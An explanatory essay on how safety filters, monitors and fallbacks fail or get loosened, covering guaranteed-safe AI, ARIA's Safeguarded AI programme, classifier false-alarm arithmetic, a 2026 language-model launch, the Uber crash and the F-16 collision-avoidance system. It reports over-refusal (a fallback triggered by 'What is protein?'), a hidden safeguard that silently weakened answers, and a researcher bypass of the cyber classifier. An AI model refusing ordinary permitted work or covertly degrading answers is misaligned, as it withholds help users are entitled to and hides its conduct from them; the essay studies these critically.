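The error signal also cannot reveal a variable that the encoder drops. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the encoder left out the block, so the predicted and observed latents could match while the ball rolled straight towards the block. Conversely, a large error may be harmless. In the tomato experiment, the error jumped when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan. The bouncing was hard to predict exactly, but it did not mean that the arm was about to miss the bin.

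### What happens after the alarm?

An alarm is useful only if the machine has a better action available. Both UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter use a fallback policy trained inside the world model, so the alarm casts doubt on the fallback as well as the planner. The search for low safety values affects how early the fallback starts, but not what it does. A car that turns at its usual rate while moving 1.5 times as fast follows a circle 1.5 times as wide. In the slippery zone, the early intervention probably left enough room for the wider turn, but the same steering could have failed if started later.

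UNISafe's fallback steers the robot towards familiar states, so it only works if at least one is within reach. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. If someone switches off the lights, every state the robot can reach may look unfamiliar, and the fallback may have no good direction to choose.

Engineers can reduce this dependence with a fallback that needs less information than the planner. For example, a car can stop without a map, although it still needs grip and enough space. But a simpler fallback can still fail. Air France 447 crashed after its flight controls had correctly switched to a simpler mode. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback in the conditions that trigger the alarm, not only in normal operation.

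### Guaranteed safe AI

A designer could instead try to build a model broad enough to include the new conditions from the start, rather than rely on alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for advanced AI. They argue that developers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself change them. They also doubt that testing can provide enough confidence. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

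A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense has three components:

- a world model, here a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, for the system within that world model.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate, allowing for more than can really happen. This extends Gurriet's condition for a valid model from the physics of one machine to everything an AI system might affect.

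Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows how valuable a good model can be. But a bridge mainly has to withstand physical loads that engineers can list and measure, and they can't list and measure a chatbot's effects on its users in the same way.

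### Can anyone build the model?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and the models that connect these symbols to the physical world are rough. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out internal software faults in the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

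Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need data on the body's initial state. A map of one millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a complete map at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

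Social effects may not have a clear specification. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms people depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context.

Supporters reply that the critics demand more than the proposal requires. Martínez Suñé points out that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can limit the probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that nobody needs to simulate a human body to check whether a DNA synthesizer can produce certain known pathogens. Leaving out the body makes the modelling far easier, but the guarantee then covers only those pathogens.

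The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be conservative and still be useful. The robot beside the wall needs only an upper limit on the draught's force, not an exact model of it. There is no such obvious limit on how people might react. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, one commenter asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology. A model in which a listener might do anything after hearing any sentence would be sound, but a filter that used it would have to block every sentence.

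Another critic in the same discussion supports runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on conditions, a monitor can check some of them while the system runs, although it has the blind spots described above.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. He expects that guaranteeing this would require continuous physical inspection.

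### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for using powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which have much in common with veto filters.

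ARIA has since stopped the programme's planned £18 million project to develop specialized machine learning and moved the money to mathematical tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, let the existing ones finish, and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. In January 2026, he told the Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time and that the most realistic course was to control and limit the harm, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of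 time for AI safety* (2026).

Ammann writes in the revised *Safeguarded AI* plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan gives this and the speed of AI progress as the reasons for its new focus on software, so the change is not a concession that the physical and social world is impossible to model. But the new focus avoids the hardest part of the dispute, because programs follow exact rules and Dickson himself expects verification to remain useful for software. In an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. More results of this kind would show that AI can make verification cheaper, but not that anyone can write an adequate model of a body or a society.

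Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems, where engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. The monitor would check whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model and report anomalies. Ammann also accepts a version of Dickson's point about inspection, since people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it describes the system they are using. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

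## Why do operators weaken their filters?

A filter that becomes more cautious whenever its model looks doubtful raises more false alarms, and the operators who deal with them often loosen it or switch it off. This sometimes removes protection that somebody later needs, but it can also correct a filter that was stricter than the danger justified.

### Fifty false alarms for each true one

Suppose a language-model service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its content classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest, which is about the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic. The classifier stops 99 harmful requests and refuses about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its refusals are mistakes.

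The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful requests. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, the same classifier would stop 990 of them, and the share of refusals that were mistaken would fall to 83%. Operators rarely know the true number, because they can't count the harmful requests that nobody notices.

### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the classifier's danger scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 5.6 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3.3 then produces roughly the error rates above.

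But the developers don't know how attackers will word their requests. If disguising harmful requests lowers their scores by 1, the classifier catches only 90% of them. To catch 99%, the developers have to lower the threshold to 2.3, which increases the number of false refusals from about 5,000 to 107,000.

The filter therefore refuses about 12,000 harmless requests for each additional disguised harmful one it stops. That many refusals may be reasonable if a missed request could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it could only help someone write spam. If no disguised requests appear, the same margin stops only one more harmful request.

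The developers can later get back to 5,000 false refusals by returning the threshold to 3.3. They can also train a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by one more unit.

| Filter | Harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 3.3 | 5,000 | 90 |
| Threshold of 2.3 | 107,000 | 99 |
| Better classifier, threshold of 3.3 | 5,000 | 99 |

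Both remedies cut false refusals by 95%, and ordinary users would notice no difference between them. The only way to tell which one the developers chose is to count the harmful requests that the filter misses. A better classifier is not always available, for instance when the filter works from a latent representation that has dropped the relevant detail.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and said it would reduce false positives later.

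When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, so a wide margin is easier to tolerate. Anthropic reported that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with a per-request refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the triggers were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that about one request in 390 triggered the fallback.

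The margin was widest in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to the older model. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic later described four categories of cybersecurity request. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth category is low-risk dual use, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction as a safety margin. Many of the refusals were therefore a policy choice rather than a classifier error, although the user is refused either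 way.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard against helping people develop advanced language models. The system weakened its answers without telling the user, instead of openly switching models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The company's reason was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas hidden ones "can be targeted more narrowly" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The argument makes sense as far as it goes, because someone who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again, so a visible filter must be broad enough to cover the rewordings.

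But users can't report an intervention as a mistake if they don't know about it, so the company loses one of its main sources of data on false positives. A researcher could also publish measurements of the model without realizing that the safeguard had affected them. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologized within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

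### A bypass and a stricter cyber classifier

The cyber classifier became stricter before it became looser. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

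According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. For this reason, and because the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, Anthropic considered it minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

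The 99% figure covers one technique that the developers had already seen, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false positives caused by the wider margin, so the public can't weigh them against the benefit.

### An 85% drop in biology fallbacks

The biology classifier, by contrast, became less strict. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should block, produced new training data from them and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own tests. Users could ask about symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

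If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Anthropic attributes the drop to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more precisely, which would correspond to the bottom row of the table. However, the company had originally chosen to block almost all biology, so part of the drop comes from narrower rules. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate for either version, so it's not possible to rule out that part of the drop came from accepting more misses.

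Anthropic loosened its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1, released in September. Its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, promises an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. This is partly because the rules now let users look for software vulnerabilities. The announcement also calls the change a 60% reduction in false positives, but some of the refusals that disappeared had been correct under the old rules. Requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) still go to a less capable model.

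### Looser filters for verified users

A penetration tester and a burglar can send identical requests, and no classifier can distinguish them by the text alone. Anthropic therefore describes the relevant context as who is doing the work and under what authorization. Verified-access programmes add this information to the situation abstraction.

An earlier safeguards report from Anthropic describes exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their organization and information security. The company now has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded the cyber program from one level of access to three and added Mythos 5.1. Verified users may still face limits. Under an earlier version of the cyber program's rules, Anthropic would not unblock prohibited uses such as ransomware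 through the ordinary application process.

OpenAI offers selected life-science institutions a similar arrangement and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Suppose security professionals receive half of the 107,000 false refusals in the earlier example. Verifying all these professionals and exempting their work would remove up to 53,500 refusals without loosening the filter for anyone else. But a thief can take over a verified account, an employee can misuse one, and an independent researcher may go unverified because they have no institution to vouch for them. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations.

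### The Uber crash in 2018

A false alarm can make a car suddenly brake hard, which may cause a rear-end collision. Uber's engineers tried to prevent this in their test vehicles. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, including as a vehicle and a bicycle, and discarded her movement history each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

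The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and in such cases the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software detected the emergency wouldn't have stopped the car in time, but it could have reduced the speed at impact to below 30 km/h.

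The car, a Volvo, also had its manufacturer's automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the computer was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report of 2018, Uber said it had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB added in its final report that Uber's radar could interfere with Volvo's, so there was also a technical reason to disable this second filter.

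The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking system on while the computer was driving.

### A filter that stays out of the pilot's way

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system's developers, who included NASA and Lockheed Martin, gave it three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would probably switch off a system that interfered with low flying.

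The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery, rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. It takes control only when further delay would leave too little room to recover. Most pilots would have pulled up well before that point, so the system rarely interrupts deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it.

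In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the resulting dive. By 2019, officials had credited the system with saving at least seven aircraft and eight pilots. These cases are unusually good evidence of a filter's benefit, because the recorded flight path shows how close the aircraft came to the ground and an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft.

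Both this system and Uber's software waited before acting on a possible emergency. The F-16's system calculates how long it can wait and still recover, whereas Uber's delay was fixed at one second, even if the car needed that second to stop. The F-16 also has an easier problem, because mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance. Even so, its system can safely intervene late only if the map and the aircraft's position are accurate and the aircraft can perform the recovery.

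### How false alarms change behaviour

Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, trusting that all is well while it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had volunteers perform a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. Missed failures mainly reduced reliance, so people spent more effort checking for themselves. False alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more than missed failures did.

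In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The least reliable alarm in the experiment was right 25% of the time. If the pattern held at much lower reliability, an operator would ignore 98% of the alarms from the classifier in the first example.

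Experienced operators don't always behave like this. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed real conflict alerts from US air traffic control. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers who received more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. One likely reason is that many of the false alerts involved aircraft that were close together, so controllers could see why they had occurred, whereas a fallback after "What is protein?" has no such obvious explanation.

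These studies are about warnings, which people can ignore one at a time. A veto filter acts without anyone's agreement, so users who distrust it have to look for a way around it, move to another service or ask the operator to loosen it. The experiments explain why false alarms make people lose confidence in a filter, but they don't measure how often an organization then loosens it too far.

### Erosion or correction?

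Those who see loosening as erosion can point out that operators learn more about a filter's refusals than about the harmful requests it misses. Raising the threshold in the example from 2.3 back to 3.3 spares users about 102,000 refusals and lets through about nine more disguised harmful requests. The company will hear about the refusals within hours but may never learn about the nine harmful requests. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, describes how pressure to save money and effort can push an organization towards the limit of safe operation, with each step seeming reasonable at the time. Operators may then take a long period without accidents as proof that the filter was too strict.

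The opposing view is that many filters start too strict, especially when developers know little about the danger. Goldman reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow them. Refusing to explain proteins prevents very little harm and makes users less willing to accept the refusals that matter.

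The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* calls the August change a loosening, which accurately describes what users can do. The published evidence suggests the change was a correction for everyday biology questions, because the old rules blocked so much obviously harmless material. It doesn't settle whether the change was also a correction near the boundary with dangerous research. Uber's delay is easier to judge, because it suppressed true alarms along with false ones and didn't help the software tell them apart.

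A developer could distinguish the two in a classifier by running the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, including disguises invented after both versions were trained, and publishing the miss rates alongside the false-positive rates. The test would have to be large, because reliably detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 independent harmful requests for each version, although testing both on the same requests can reduce the number. Real traffic with 100 harmful requests in 10 million would supply them far too slowly, even if somebody could identify them all.

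Testing both versions with equally intensive attacks would also help. Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, as it had for Fable 5. Such a test can reveal a disastrous loosening but not a modest rise in the miss rate.

When the rules change as well, independent experts could judge a random sample of the newly permitted requests without knowing which version had blocked them. Dated records of each decision would also help, because a margin that allows for uncertainty should shrink when new evidence reduces that uncertainty. If it shrinks after complaints alone, erosion is the more likely explanation. Fable 5's cyber margin both shrank and grew during 2026, which doesn't fit steady erosion, although it grew while the government was restricting the model.

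Car engineers can get more direct evidence by replaying recorded drives and checking what happened after each alarm the software suppressed. An alarm was probably false if the road stayed clear, and probably real if the human operator had to brake hard a moment later. A rising share of real alarms among those suppressed would show, before anyone was hurt, that the filter had become too loose.
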